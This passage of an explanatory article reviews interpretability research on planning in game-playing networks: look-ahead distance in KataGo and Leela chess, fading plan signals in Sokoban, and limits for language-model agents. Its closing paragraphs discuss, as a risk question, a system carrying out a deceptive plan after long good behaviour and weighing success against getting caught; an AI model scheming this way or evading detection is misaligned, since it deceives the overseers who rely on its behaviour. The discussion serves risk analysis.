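Seven moves is close to the average distance of the captures in KataGo's ring traps, which was between six and nine moves. But the chess measurements come from a different game and a different kind of network, so they do not show how far ahead KataGo's network looks. The methods may also miss information spread over many squares. Cruz adds that the methods cannot be used to tell whether the chess network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

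*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that when a chess network plays at a higher skill level, its calculation of knight forks shifts to later layers. Depth here refers to layers in the network, not to how many moves ahead it calculates.

In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, distance seems to cause failures directly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban-playing network in which the internal signals that represent a plan can fade before the plan is complete. When the researchers adjusted the network's parameters, the signals travelled further and the network solved a level it had failed. A learned planner may therefore have poor foresight for reasons other than rarity.

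### Finding the right move and playing another

A learned planner can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong choice. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same chess network's final step, which turns internal values into move probabilities, after each layer. This shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers changed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the output from an earlier layer favored the right move but the final output did not.

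The look-ahead still worked in these failed puzzles. A classifier could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The value network also rated the right move above the chosen one in 97% of the failed puzzles. About 87% of the failed puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the policy network preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games.

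They tested this by changing the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate, more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved. This supports their explanation, although it does not show exactly how the network represents safety.

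Sandmann and colleagues also tested the failed puzzles with the search that Leela Chess Zero uses in training. This search gave the right move 93% of its visits on average. The network would have learned to prefer the right move if these positions had come up in training, but the researchers think they most likely never did. KataGo's rings are harder to correct this way because its training search is often too small to find the right move.

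*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in a newer Leela network that involves almost no distance. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network chose a different move. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the checkmate, changed that choice, as did switching off the internal signal that marks the g2 pawn.

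| White's move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the pawn's signal off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. They chose this single position as an illustration, and if the other moves also win, preferring one of them does little harm. But the pattern resembles KataGo's misjudgement of rings, where changing one stone could greatly alter the evaluation without changing who was winning.

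### Language models and patient plans

Jenner and colleagues caution that their results "don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs" (large language models). There is some direct evidence that language models plan over short distances. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, chose a goal for a line of text in advance and used it to shape the preceding words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the studies of look-ahead in chess and Sokoban as "task-specific and horizon-bound".

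None of these distances limits what a language-model agent can plan. An agent can write down a plan, carry out one step and revise the rest, so it does not have to represent the whole plan internally at once. Its judgement of whether the plan will work could still be wrong, particularly if the plan depends on a situation unlike those in its training.

These Go and chess studies also do not test whether a trained system could carry out a deceptive plan in which it behaves well for a long time to pursue a different goal later. Jenner and colleagues say only that systems that learn to optimize for something internally could pose new risks, and that networks like Leela's might be useful for studying them.

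KataGo's poor foresight is no reason for comfort, because a system decides whether to attempt a plan based on its own estimate of success, which may be far too high. Suppose a system assigns +1 to success and −1 to getting caught. If it estimates that the plan has a 99% chance of working, its expected gain is 0.98 and it goes ahead. If the true chance is 20%, the average result is a loss of 0.6. The overestimate makes the system more likely to attempt a plan that will probably fail, and a failed attempt can still do harm.
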